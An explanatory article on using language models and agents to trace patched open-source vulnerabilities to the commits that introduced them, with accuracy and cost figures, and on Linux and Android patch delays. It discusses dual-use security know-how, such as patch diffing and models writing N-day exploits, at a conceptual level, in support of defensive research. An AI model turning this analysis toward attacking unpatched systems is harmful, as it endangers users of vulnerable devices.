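# Language-model analysis of patched open-source vulnerabilities: who it helps and what disclosure rules apply

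## What is a patched vulnerability, and why can it still be attacked?

A patched vulnerability is a security flaw for which the software's developers have published a fix, called a patch. The patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Many get it late and some never do, so attackers keep exploiting flaws that developers fixed months or years earlier. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and copy, the patch is also public, and a careful reader can use it to work out the flaw.

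That reading used to require a specialist. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of it. Given a repair, they can help find when the flaw entered the program and therefore which versions have it, and some can write a working attack. Whether this helps the people who maintain software more than the people who attack it depends on how flaws enter software and get fixed, which is easiest to see by following one flaw.

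### One bug from start to finish

This example uses an invented bug. Suppose a volunteer project maintains a library for passing messages between devices on a network. A library is code that other programs build in. The developers store its history as a chain of commits, each of which records one change to the codebase, with the code differences and a written message.

In 2020 a developer commits a function that copies each incoming message into a space of 256 bytes without checking the message's length. This does no harm, because the only code that uses the function passes it messages of 64 bytes. In March 2023 another developer, working in a different file, commits a change that lets outside devices send messages of any length. Now a message longer than 256 bytes runs past the end of the space and overwrites the memory next to it.

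The March 2023 change is the bug-inducing commit, meaning the commit after which the vulnerability exists. The flawed function is three years older, but nobody could have attacked it before that change. *LLMBisect* (2025), a paper on a tool that uses language models to find such commits, applies the same rule. When several commits contribute to a bug, it counts the last one, because nobody can trigger the bug before then.

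Version 3.0 of the library comes out in April 2023 with the flaw, and every later release inherits it. A Linux distribution (a packaged operating system) ships version 4.1, a manufacturer builds 3.2 into its home routers, and a maker of hospital scanners stays on 2.8. The original project is called upstream, and the distributions, products and devices that carry copies of its code are called downstream. Running downstream copies is normal for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and many servers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, most Linux installations run older "stable" versions or a vendor's own version, which take only selected patches from upstream.

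Nobody notices the bug for two years, which is also normal. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) traced 125,183 kernel bugs from the commit that introduced them to the commit that fixed them. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, and 13.5% lasted five years or more. Most were not known security flaws, so the figures are only a rough guide to how long vulnerabilities last. Throughout this time the library's flaw is a zero-day vulnerability, meaning that the maintainers have no fix available, usually because they do not know about the flaw.

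In May 2025 a researcher finds the flaw. She reports it privately to the maintainers and agrees with them on a schedule for publishing the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it secret until the agreed date. This period is called the embargo, and its permitted length varies considerably between projects. Her report includes a proof of concept, an input or program that shows that someone can trigger the flaw. Hers is a 300-byte message that crashes the library. Similarly, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires every report to include a way to reproduce the problem and the range of affected versions.

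On 3 June 2025 the maintainers publicly commit the fix, two new lines that reject any message longer than 256 bytes. Six days later they release version 5.4. From 3 June the flaw is an N-day vulnerability, one that is publicly known or already patched while some systems remain unpatched. The N stands for the number of days since the flaw became public. Zero-day and N-day are two stages of the same flaw, and it can do damage in either.

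A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record follows. It is the public catalogue entry that identifies a vulnerability and should list the affected versions. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* describe the identifier as a way for different parties to be confident that they mean the same vulnerability, which is the record's main purpose. According to the CVE Program's *Using Vulnogram with CVE Services*, a record also needs the affected products, a description and a reference.

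The Linux kernel's CVE team automatically assigns a CVE number only once a fix is in a stable version, and it tracks the entry by the commit that made the fix, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*. Anyone who waits for the CVE record therefore learns of the fix later than someone who watches the commits. The public data on which versions are vulnerable is also usually incomplete or inaccurate, according to *LLMBisect*, which cites earlier studies.

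Once a fix is public, people install it at different times. The patch gap for a given system is the time between the fix becoming public and that system installing it.

| Who runs the library | Version | Has the flaw? | What happens after 3 June 2025 | Patch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user who always takes the newest release | 5.3 | Yes | Installs 5.4 on release day | 6 days |
| A server on the Linux distribution | 4.1 | Yes | Installs the distribution's repaired 4.1 | 24 days |
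| A home router | 3.2 | Yes | The manufacturer never issues an update | No end |
| A hospital scanner | 2.8 | No | Needs no repair | None |

The distribution takes longer because moving its users from 4.1 to 5.4 might break other programs. Its engineers instead backport the fix, which means they adapt a fix made for the newest version to an older version still in use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* requires that a fix or an equivalent already exist in the main upstream version before it can go into a stable one. Older versions therefore get the fix after the public has had a chance to read it.

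The last row of the table, the affected version range, is the reason people care where a bug came from. This range is the set of releases that contain a vulnerability, from the bug-inducing commit up to the fix, and here it runs from 3.0 to 5.3. Finding it requires bug bisection, which means identifying the commit that introduced the bug, here by reasoning back from the fix. If an analyst wrongly picks the 2020 commit, which added the function that the fix repairs, the scanner maker spends weeks testing and certifying an update it does not need. Picking a commit from 2024 is a worse mistake, because the router drops off the list and its manufacturer wrongly believes it is safe.

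Version numbers can mislead even when the range of affected versions is right. If the scanner maker had copied the March 2023 feature into its own 2.8, its scanners would have the flaw too, despite their version number. Whether a given copy has the flaw depends on whether it contains the bug-inducing commit.

Sometimes the developer who fixes a bug also names its origin, so nobody has to trace it. Kernel developers do this with a line in the commit message that begins with "Fixes:" and identifies the faulty commit. The line is meant for defenders. A revision of the kernel's guidance archived on Patchew explains that it shows where an issue originated and helps the stable team determine which versions are affected. But the line is often missing. Qu found it on about 28% of the kernel commits that mention a fix in some form, though this is a rough measure because many of those commits presumably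 correct spelling and other minor errors. When the line is present, it is usually right. *LLMBisect* reports a manual check of these lines for a sample of 200 kernel vulnerabilities, which led to 11 corrections.

### What a fix gives away

A fix reveals the flaw because it has to change the faulty code. In the invented library, the two new lines reject messages longer than 256 bytes. Anyone who reads them learns that earlier versions accepted such messages and which function handled them, and can guess what happened next. The commit message, which attackers can also read, probably explains the rest, since colleagues have to review the change and downstream engineers have to decide whether they need it. For the same reason, kernel developers ask contributors to describe what triggers a bug and the crashes it causes.

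Patch diffing means comparing software before and after a fix to learn what the flaw was. It also works on closed software such as Windows, where the attacker has to compare compiled programs, which is much harder. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because "the patch itself provides a roadmap to the bug". An attacker who reads the patch already knows where to look, so they don't have to search the whole program as they would for a zero-day.

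Maintainers can try to reveal less by publishing a silent fix, which is a security fix that isn't labeled as one. The two lines would then appear under a message such as "tidy up message handling". Some fixes are silent by accident. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it is often not evident that a bug could be exploited when a developer fixes it, and the kernel's CVE team will sometimes miss a fix that should have received a CVE number.

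An attacker who knows about the flaw still has to do more work to use it. The researcher's 300-byte message crashes the library, which can be serious if the library runs in a system that must not stop, but the attacker gains nothing beyond the stoppage. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to gain something an attacker should not have, such as control of the machine. To turn the crash into an exploit, an attacker has to control what the overlong message overwrites and get past the protections in modern systems.

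Xiao and colleagues used separate tests for proofs of concept and exploits when they evaluated language models on patches for the Firefox browser. They accepted a proof of concept if it crashed the old version and left the patched one running. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the browser's sandbox, the barrier around code from web pages, should have blocked. Reports about what AI can do with a patch often fail to distinguish the two, and a claim that a model "reproduced" a vulnerability usually refers to the crash.

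### WannaCry

The 2017 WannaCry attack is a famous case of harm inside the patch gap. It hit Windows, which is not open source, but the gap works the same way. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows network file sharing on 14 March 2017. On 12 May, 59 days later, WannaCry began to spread from computer to computer through that flaw. It was ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a machine's files and demands payment to restore them. Microsoft observed that it appeared to hit computers without the patch.

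The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that the attack affected at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Health officials estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. The infected organisations ran Windows systems that they had not patched or that Microsoft no longer supported, although the health service's technology body had sent critical alerts in March and April. Some old versions of Windows had no patch at first. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-012* (2017), from the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, lists Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003 as having none in March.

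The WannaCry attackers used an exploit that others had written, not one derived from the patch. According to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, it was among the exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers put it on the internet on 14 April, a month after the patch and four weeks before the attack. Xiao and colleagues list WannaCry among their examples of how slow patch diffing used to be, but the 59 days between the patch and the attack are no evidence of how fast anyone can turn a patch into an exploit. The attack is good evidence that a great many machines stay vulnerable for two months after a patch, and that this can force hospitals to turn patients away.

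### The dual-use question

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it serves both protective and harmful ends. Here, the dual-use knowledge is which commit introduced the bug and therefore which versions contain it. From this, the router manufacturer learns that version 3.2 needs a repair, while an attacker learns that routers running version 3.2 are vulnerable and that the hospital scanners are not worth attacking through this bug. Nobody can phrase the information so that it helps the manufacturer but is useless to the attacker.

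How much the tool helps the manufacturer or the attacker depends on what each could do without it, and it may not help the attacker at all. If the fix already has a correct "Fixes:" line, the tool adds nothing for either of them. If that line is missing or wrong, the manufacturer has to read through years of commits, pay someone else to do it, or install the fix without knowing whether it is needed. The attacker can read the commits too, but may also have the easier option of trying the attack on a device to see whether it works.

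A sentence naming the affected versions is also different from an exploit. Xiao and colleagues point out that besides writing the exploit, attackers in a real campaign have to find targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection. Knowing the affected versions helps mainly with choosing targets. A model that writes the exploit removes the need for expertise in reverse engineering, historically the scarcest requirement for an attack. The same model may be able to trace a bug to its origin and write an exploit for it, but evidence that models write exploits well doesn't show that tracing bugs is dangerous.

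The effect of language-model analysis should therefore be compared with what defenders and attackers could do without it. For defenders, the measure is how much sooner vulnerable systems are repaired when a model can help trace a patched bug to its origin. For attackers, who already have the public fix, it is how much easier the model makes it to reach systems that are still unpatched.

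## How do language models trace a patched bug to the change that introduced it?

Tools for bug bisection start from the fix, gather earlier commits that might have introduced the flaw, and choose one of them. For about twenty years, programs did this with fixed rules. Designers built language-model tools mainly to correct the failures of those rules.

### Older methods

The best-known rule is SZZ, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It takes the lines that a fix deletes and finds the commit that last changed each one. Git, which most open-source projects use to track changes, can do this with the command "git blame". The assumption is that the last change to a faulty line introduced the fault.

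Many fixes delete no lines. The fix to the invented library only added two lines, so SZZ would have had nothing to trace. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count for the Linux kernel in which 17.47% of bug fixes delete no lines, and in another 7.20% the bug was introduced in a different file. Tracing deleted lines cannot find the origin of the bug in either case.

Even when a fix deletes lines, the last commit to touch them may only have changed the spacing or renamed a variable. Later versions of SZZ filter out such changes. V-SZZ (2022), a version for vulnerabilities, traces each line back to the commit that first added it, because vulnerabilities often date from early in a program's development.

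That rule fails when an old line was harmless until something else changed. *LLMBisect* gives an example from the kernel's temperature-management code, where an old line set a pointer to null. A later commit added a line further down that used the pointer, which could crash the kernel. The fix deletes the old line, so V-SZZ picks the commit that wrote it instead of the later commit that made the crash possible.

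V0Finder (2021) takes the whole function as it stood just before the fix and looks for a match in older versions, ignoring superficial differences. If an older version has no match, V0Finder treats it as safe. It can therefore wrongly identify a harmless edit to the function as the change that introduced the bug. In the temperature example, it picked a commit that had added an unrelated check to the function.

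SymBisect (2024) starts from a proof of concept instead of relying on the fix. It checks whether a given version has the flaw using symbolic execution, which works out what a program could do across many possible inputs instead of running it on one. But most Linux kernel vulnerabilities have no public proof of concept, and SymBisect handles only two kinds of memory error.

These criticisms come from the makers of a competing tool, but similar tools also did poorly in an outside test. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve tools on 1,128 vulnerabilities in nine C and C++ projects. No tool produced exactly the right list of affected versions for more than 45% of the vulnerabilities. V-SZZ did so for 41.5%, and VUDDY, which matches whole functions much as V0Finder does, did so for 21.5%.

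### A bug that defeats the older methods

The main example in *LLMBisect* is a bug in n_gsm, a Linux driver that lets a modem carry several channels over one serial line. When a connection closes, a clean-up function stops the driver's timers and frees its resources. But if the modem's status changed at the wrong moment, the driver queued more data and restarted a timer that the clean-up had just stopped. By then many of the resources it relied on had been freed, and the kernel crashed.

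The fix adds a check to gsm_modem_update(), which handles status changes, so that the function stops early if the connection is already dead. The earlier commit that created the timer introduced the bug. That commit changed the code that queues data and the code that cleans up, but not gsm_modem_update().

SZZ and V-SZZ need deleted lines, and this fix has none. V0Finder examines only the function that the fix changed, and the bug-inducing commit didn't change that function. SymBisect has no proof of concept to start from, and it doesn't support this kind of timing bug. Another commit substantially rewrote gsm_modem_update() itself and could easily be mistaken for the bug-inducing one.

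The best clue is in the fix's commit message, which says the bug occurs when the modem's status changes after the clean-up function, gsm_cleanup_mux(), has run. The bug-inducing commit had changed that function. A person reading the message would know to look at that function, but the older tools analyze only code.

### How LLMBisect works

LLMBisect uses a language model that can read both the code and the messages. It begins by making three separate lists of candidate commits:

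- The function list contains every past commit that changed a function the fix also changed. It is usually the longest.
- For the line list, the model reads the fix and picks out the lines that matter to the flaw, and the tool collects the commits that touched them. These can be lines that the fix left alone. If a fix only adds a check on a number, for example, the important line may be a later one that uses the number. This list is 81% shorter than the function list on average.
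- For the message list, the tool searches the fix's commit message for the names of functions, data structures and variables, and for references to earlier commits. It then collects the commits that match, but only from among those that changed the same files as the fix.

A simple way to choose among the candidate commits is to show them to the model one at a time, newest first, and stop at the first one it accepts. The search starts with the newest because the bug-inducing commit is by definition the last one that contributed to the bug. *LLMBisect* tested this baseline on the function list, and it found the right commit for only 30.5% of bugs. The model accepted candidates too readily, so the search usually stopped too soon.

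The full tool therefore has the model check every candidate on a list, instead of stopping early, and keeps those the model accepts. The model then compares the accepted candidates side by side and picks the one it judges most likely to have introduced the bug. This leaves at most one candidate from each of the three lists. The model compares these seven times, because its answer can vary from run to run, and the tool takes the most frequent answer.

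For the n_gsm bug, the function list had 3 candidate commits, the line list 2 and the message list 35. The model considered each candidate separately, which left 1, 1 and 20 respectively. Only the message list contained the right commit. The model picked it from the remaining 20, then chose it over the other finalists in all seven votes.

The method keeps the lists separate until the end because the model makes more mistakes when it compares many commits at once, and because most of the wrong candidates come from the function list.

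### How accurate it is

*LLMBisect* reports a test on 200 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 100 with CVE numbers from 2023 and 100 from 2024. Each had a "Fixes:" line naming the bug-inducing commit, which the researchers checked by hand and hid from the tool. Using OpenAI's o1, the tool found the right commit for 182 vulnerabilities, or 91%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Accuracy was 92% for 2023 and 90% for 2024. The 2024 vulnerabilities became public after the model's training data ended, so the result probably doesn't come only from memorized answers.

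On the same 200 vulnerabilities, V-SZZ scored 51% and V0Finder 33%. The paper gives their average as 41.5%, though the two figures average 42%. The researchers couldn't run SymBisect on this set for lack of proofs of concept, so they ran their own tool, LLMBisect, on the 32 bugs from SymBisect's original test. SymBisect got 24 right and LLMBisect 29.

Most of the improvement over the 30.5% baseline comes from comparing candidates side by side, which raised accuracy to 77.5% while still using only the function list. Switching to the line list raised it to 81.5%, using both lists to 84%, adding the message list to 87%, and adding the seven votes to 91%. The later gains are small, and the last amounts to eight more bugs traced correctly.

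The 30.5% baseline is also rather weak. In another baseline, the model read as many recent candidates as it could at once and picked one, which got 58%. Comparing against that result is probably a better way to measure what the elaborate design adds to a model of o1's ability.

#### From the right commit to the right versions

To score the list of affected versions that follows from a tool's chosen commit, researchers use precision and recall. Precision is the share of the versions on a tool's list that really are affected. Recall is the share of the affected versions that made it onto the list. F1 combines the two:

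F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 10 releases are affected and a tool lists 20, including all 10, its recall is 100% and its precision is 50%, which gives an F1 of 67%. A tool can't get a high F1 by listing every release, or by listing only the one or two most likely to be affected.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBisect | 96.5% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| V-SZZ | 71.4% | 98.0% | 82.6% |
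| V0Finder | 96.6% | 36.7% | 53.2% |

Of the older tools, V-SZZ tends to pick a commit that is too old, so it lists versions that were never vulnerable, while V0Finder tends to pick one that is too recent, so it misses most of the affected versions. LLMBisect picks a commit that is too old far less often than V-SZZ, and one that is too recent far less often than V0Finder.

This test counted only major releases of the main kernel, such as 5.0 and 5.1. It doesn't show how well the tool works on the stable and vendor versions that most Linux machines run, each of which has a different mix of backported commits. Chen and colleagues found that most of the tools they tested did markedly worse on projects that maintain several branches at once.

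Tools also tend to score better at identifying affected versions than at identifying the commit that introduced the bug, since two commits a few days apart usually end up in the same release. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents D-SZZ, a tool with an F1 of 76% for finding the right commit in the text editor Vim and 95% for finding the affected versions. The version score is more relevant for deciding who needs a patch.

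#### What it costs

The median cost was about $3.30 per vulnerability at o1's prices, and the average was about $4.90. Costs ranged from 30 cents to $41, depending mostly on how much history the model had to read. Chen and colleagues needed about half an hour of expert work per vulnerability to establish the affected versions by hand. The model is cheaper, but the saving is modest for a single bug and matters more to someone with hundreds to trace.

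Accuracy depended heavily on the model. It fell to 65.5% with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and was 71% with Meta's open model Llama 3. Most of GPT-4o's errors came when it had to compare several plausible commits, the step the whole design depends on.

### Where it fails

For ten of the 18 bugs that LLMBisect got wrong, the model could not have chosen the right commit because it wasn't on any of the three lists. In eight of those ten, the bug-inducing commit changed none of the files that the fix changed, so it could not appear on the lists, which draw on the history of those files. Searching every file would be very expensive because it would mean considering nearly every commit in the kernel. The researchers also found that adding the functions that call the repaired one would not have helped with any of the eight.

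In the other two of the ten, the bug was in a different part of the right file, and the commit message contained no usable hint. In the remaining eight failures, the model passed over the right commit, four times when it compared the candidates on one list and four times in the final vote. The lists in the first four cases averaged 84 plausible candidates, compared with 36.5 overall.

#### The dependence on commit messages

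When the researchers removed every commit message and reran the test, accuracy fell from 91% to 71%. In the n_gsm case, all seven of the model's votes then went to a plausible but wrong commit, the one that had rewritten gsm_modem_update().

Linux kernel commit messages are unusually good, and all 200 test cases came from developers careful enough to add a "Fixes:" line. *LLMBisect* acknowledges that such developers may write better messages than others. Some messages may also have contained the answer. The researchers removed the "Fixes:" lines, but a developer can also refer to the earlier commit in the body of the message, and the message list includes any commit mentioned there.

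Qi and colleagues ran the tool on other software. Because o1 is no longer available, they replaced it with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The tool scored 66% on Linux fixes, 49% on the network tool tcpdump, 37% on a mixture of recent vulnerabilities from 205 projects, and 31% on Vim. V-SZZ, which uses no language model, had an F1 of 67% on Vim.

Qi and colleagues were promoting their own tool, and the weaker model may explain much of the drop from 91% to 66% on Linux. The model can't explain the drop from Linux to the other projects, because it was the same throughout. They think the commit messages are the likely cause. In one case where the tool failed, the whole message was "Fixed #2581". The 91% is therefore good evidence about well-documented Linux fixes, but rather poor evidence about the small volunteer projects whose users may need the help most.

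### Other designs

Several research groups have added a language model to SZZ in simpler ways. In LLM4SZZ (2025), the model picks out the buggy statements around a fix, the tool traces them with git blame, and the model then judges whether each resulting commit introduced the bug. When Chen and colleagues tested LLM4SZZ with a version of Llama, it found the exact affected versions for 40.7% of vulnerabilities, no better than V-SZZ.

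Vercation also has a model pick out the vulnerable statements, but it then searches the history for code with a similar structure instead of tracing individual lines. Qi and colleagues, again using GPT-5-mini in place of the original model, measured an F1 of 66% on Vim and only 27% on Linux. When the model fails to find the vulnerable statements, Vercation falls back on the lines that the fix deleted, and then it has the same problems as other methods that start from deleted lines.

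A language model may not be necessary. *Accurate Identification of the Vulnerability-Introducing Commit* (Guo and He, NDSS security conference, February 2026) describes VicDiff, a tool that relies on conventional program analysis. VicDiff discards the parts of a fix that don't affect the program's behavior, such as comments and renamed functions. It then compares the program's flow before and after the fix to classify each remaining change as, for example, a missing check or a misplaced statement. From this it works out a sequence of statements that together make up the flaw, including ones the fix didn't touch, and follows the sequence back through the code's history until it no longer matches.

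Guo and He report 94.94% accuracy and 86.92% recall on 6,920 vulnerabilities, far more than in any test of a language-model tool described here. The bugs and the scoring differ from those in *LLMBisect*, so the two results don't show which tool is better. They do suggest that much of V-SZZ's weakness comes from its crude rules, and that careful rules can work well.

### Results with newer models

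The models in the *LLMBisect* test date from 2024, but using a newer model does not always raise a tool's score much. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) found that LLM4SZZ's F1 on 200 Linux bugs was 0.64 with GPT-4o mini, 0.61 with GPT-5.2 and 0.65 with Claude Opus 4.5. LLM4SZZ gets its candidate commits from git blame, so even a better model can't choose a commit that git blame misses.

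Letting the model search for itself did help. Risse and Böhme gave Claude Opus 4.5 a folder with the past changes to every file the fix had modified, along with ordinary tools for searching and reading text. A model that decides its own next step and acts on what it finds is called an agent. The agent scored 0.81 on the same 200 bugs, against 0.54 for the original SZZ.

The agent took short snippets from the fix or its message, typically about 21 characters long, and searched for them instead of reading the whole folder, which could hold more than a thousand commits. One fix replaced a call to fsleep(), a function that wasn't allowed in that part of the kernel. The agent searched for "fsleep" and found the commit that had added the call. This is similar to SZZ, but the agent can also search for a name that occurs only in the message, so it can handle fixes that delete nothing.

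Risse and Böhme also tested 100 Linux fixes published after Claude Opus 4.5's training data ended, to check whether it had memorised the answers. The best combination of model and software, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.86 at 38 cents per bug. MiniMax M2.5, an open model, scored 0.79 at 4 cents per bug. That is roughly an eightieth of the cost of the median *LLMBisect* run, though *LLMBisect* was tested on a somewhat different set of bugs.

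The agents also depended less on good commit messages. In an earlier version of the design, hiding the fix's message lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.73. But the agents still could not trace bugs that came from other files, because the folder covered only the files that the fix had changed. Such bugs accounted for 4 of the 13 failures that Risse and Böhme examined.

Lyu and colleagues tried to remove this limit. Their agent, running on GPT-5-mini, can search the entire codebase and look for commits that added or removed a particular name. They report that its F1 was up to 27.2% higher than LLM4SZZ's, and that its recall for bugs from other files was up to four times as high. The recall gain starts from a very low base because tools that rely on git blame find almost none of these bugs.

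*MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu et al., 2026) divides the work among several agents. One writes an explanation of the flaw from the fix and the CVE description, and another checks it. Others discard the irrelevant parts of the fix and choose a line to trace, and the last steps back through that line's history until the flaw is no longer there. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of eight models, it scored 0.74 on 100 C and C++ vulnerabilities, slightly above V-SZZ's 0.71 on the same set. The design needs a CVE description, which may not exist until some time after the fix is public.

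The newest model in any of these tests is Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave it the least guidance of any test. They ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming agent, with a copy of the project's history and a request to find the commit that had caused the bug, but no list of candidates and no method. It scored 0.77 on 79 bugs in Java programs and beat all ten specialised tools they tried, including Risse and Böhme's agent running on the same model. Each attempt cost about 17 cents and took about 50 seconds.

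When Kondo and colleagues removed every commit message from the history, as in the *LLMBisect* test, the agent's score fell only from 0.77 to 0.75, although it took more steps. They tested ordinary Java bugs, so the result may not hold for kernel vulnerabilities. Still, it suggests that earlier systems depended on good messages partly because they used older models and rigid designs.

| Source | Tool and model | Bugs tested | F1 for the right commit | Cost per bug |
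|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMBisect* | LLMBisect, o1 | 200 Linux vulnerabilities | 0.91 | $3.30 (median) |
| Qi and colleagues | LLMBisect, GPT-5-mini | Linux fixes | 0.66 | – |
| Qi and colleagues | LLMBisect, GPT-5-mini | 783 vulnerabilities in other C and C++ software | 0.31 to 0.49 | – |
| Cao and colleagues | MAS-SZZ, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 C and C++ vulnerabilities | 0.74 | – |
| Risse and Böhme | Search agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 recent Linux fixes | 0.86 | $0.38 (average) |
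| Kondo and colleagues | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 79 Java bugs | 0.77 | $0.17 (average) |

For a tool that names one commit per bug, F1 equals the share it gets right, so the 91% for LLMBisect appears here as 0.91. The table is not a ranking, because the bugs differ and some groups took more care than others to hide the answer. Kondo and colleagues removed every reference to the bug-inducing commit from the fixes' commit messages. They also edited 32 messages to remove subtler clues, such as a description of the feature that had caused the bug.

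Another difficulty is that the official answers are not always reliable. Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 bugs on which Claude Code had disagreed with the official answer at least once. They judged that the agent was wrong on 6, the official answer was wrong on 7, and the other 9 had no single right answer. In four of those nine, as in the invented library, one commit wrote the flawed code and a later one made it possible to trigger. After they corrected or removed the doubtful cases, the agent's score on the remaining 67 bugs rose to 0.94. That somewhat overstates the agent's accuracy, because they looked for errors mainly where it had disagreed with the official answer, and removing ambiguous bugs makes the test easier. Human experts have the same trouble, and Chen and colleagues' two annotators, each with eight years' experience, initially disagreed on 11.9% of the vulnerabilities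 they labelled.

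## Why do patched bugs stay open downstream, and what does knowing their origin fix?

A vendor can use bug bisection to find out whether its copy of a program contains a flaw. The vendor still has to adapt the fix, test it and get it onto customers' machines, which can take months even when the version data are perfect. How much bisection can shorten the patch gap therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from working out whether the copy is affected.

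### How long fixes take

*An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how long patches took to get from the upstream Linux kernel into 21 branches belonging to eight distributions. A branch is a separately maintained version of a program's code. Most of the 21 are based on a long-term branch, a stable version of the kernel that upstream developers keep fixing for years.

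In *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (2021), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues followed fixes from Google's Android security bulletins to more than 20 phone models. Most phone makers do not publish a usable history of their code, so the researchers built a tool that checks compiled kernels for fixes.

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) give newer figures for 17 kernel vulnerabilities that an ordinary Android app could exploit. They checked Google's monthly kernel releases for phone makers and the software it ships on the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues give the delay for the 18 Firefox fixes in their tests.

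| Software | Delay after the fix became public | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arch and Fedora | Nearly all patches arrived within 100 days | Li and colleagues |
| Amazon Linux and Google's common Android kernel | About 20% of patches took 100 days or more | Li and colleagues |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise | About 20% of patches took more than 300 days | Li and colleagues |
| Android phones from several makers | Nearly half of vulnerabilities took roughly 200 days or more, and 10% to 30% took at least a year | Zhang and colleagues |
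| Google's monthly Android kernels | Median of 21.5 days | Shehada and Qian |
| Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 | Median of 181 days | Shehada and Qian |
| Firefox | Median of 19 days | Xiao and colleagues |

The Linux distribution figures cover all bug fixes, and security fixes may move faster. The Pixel median is based on only eight combinations of vulnerability and phone. It excludes nine more that Google still had not patched when the study ended, after a median of 154 days. Excluding unfinished cases also lowers the median for the monthly kernels. It rose from 21.5 days to at least 71.4 when Shehada and Qian included them.

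All these delays end when the repaired code or product is released. The patch gap for a given user is longer, because the user still has to install the release.

The two phone studies are hard to compare, but the newer result is not encouraging. Google makes the Pixel and maintains the Android kernel, so one would expect a Pixel to get fixes sooner than most phones did in 2021.

### Separate copies and overlooked fixes

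A fix may pass through five versions of the kernel on its way to an Android phone: the upstream version, a long-term branch, Google's common Android kernel, the chip maker's version and the phone maker's version. Different organisations maintain them, and each usually waits for the one before it. According to Zhang and colleagues, chip makers tend to take security fixes from Google instead of directly from Linux, because Google has already checked that they work with Android. This saves the chip makers work, but it adds a step before the fixes reach phones.

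Any of these teams can fall behind for ordinary reasons. Ubuntu's maintainers normally copied patches into version 18.04 in batches from long-term branches, but Li and colleagues found a 144-day period when they copied none. The maintainers said the company had been busy with other tasks. The longest such pause at Oracle, which maintains its own Linux kernel, was 233 days.

During the pauses, Ubuntu's engineers picked out 1.7 individual fixes a day for flaws with CVE numbers, compared with 0.58 at other times. The pauses therefore probably did most harm by delaying fixes that nobody had recognised as security fixes.

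Cryptocurrencies have the same problem. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022), one of the few studies of it outside Linux, covers 47 vulnerabilities and five currencies whose developers started from a copy of Bitcoin's code. All five took between several months and a few years to apply Bitcoin's fixes. In two of them, Digibyte and Monacoin, the pattern of delays suggests that developers imported Bitcoin's changes at regular intervals, regardless of when a security fix came out.

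Even a single company can maintain many copies. Google makes dated releases from each main Android kernel and afterwards adds only selected fixes to them. A release that fixed one vulnerability was available on 1 July 2026, but on 15 September the Pixel 10 was still on an older, unpatched release. Google had sent the phone three software updates in those 76 days, and two of them updated the kernel without including the fix.

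Maintainers also overlook fixes. Those responsible for the long-term kernel branches have to scan a few hundred upstream commits a day and decide which to copy. Li and colleagues found that 30% of the patches in these branches arrived out of order, after patches that were newer upstream, which suggests that maintainers missed them at first and came back later. Half of the out-of-order patches took more than 100 days to arrive, while all the others took less than 80.

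### Backporting and testing

As a downstream copy ages, its code differs increasingly from the upstream code. The upstream fix may then no longer fit, and an engineer has to rewrite the fix. Large patches are presumably harder to adapt. Li and colleagues found that patches of more than 75 lines were about two to three times as common among patches that arrived out of order.

A distribution can avoid much of this work by moving to a new kernel version every two or three months. Arch and Fedora do this, and they had the shortest delays in the study. But each new version also brings all of its new features and their bugs. Companies that sell to businesses generally prefer to keep an old version for years and patch it.

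Copying patches one at a time carries the same risk, though a smaller one, because some patches contain bugs. SUSE copies more patches than any other distribution in the study, and its branches took in 14% to 18% of the bugs that developers introduced upstream while those branches were in use. A vendor therefore has good reason to test a security fix before sending it to customers, even though attackers can read the fix in the meantime.

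Testing a fix can take downstream vendors a long time. In July and August 2022, the chip designer Arm released fixes for five bugs in the driver for its Mali graphics processors, which many Android phones use. According to Dark Reading's *'Patch Lag' Leaves Millions of Android Devices Vulnerable*, Google's security research team, Project Zero, checked its test devices months later and found every one still vulnerable. The Android and Pixel teams said they were still testing Arm's fix and would deliver it in the coming weeks. Google's own researchers had found the bugs, so the company must have known about them.

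### Rollouts, maintenance windows and the end of support

Users often don't get a finished fix until the next scheduled release. Firefox is close to the best case, since it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them. Even so, the median time between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and the release that contained it was 19 days. Xiao and colleagues report that Mozilla has since moved its point releases, the small updates between major versions, from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. This should shorten the wait considerably, though they give no median for the new schedule.

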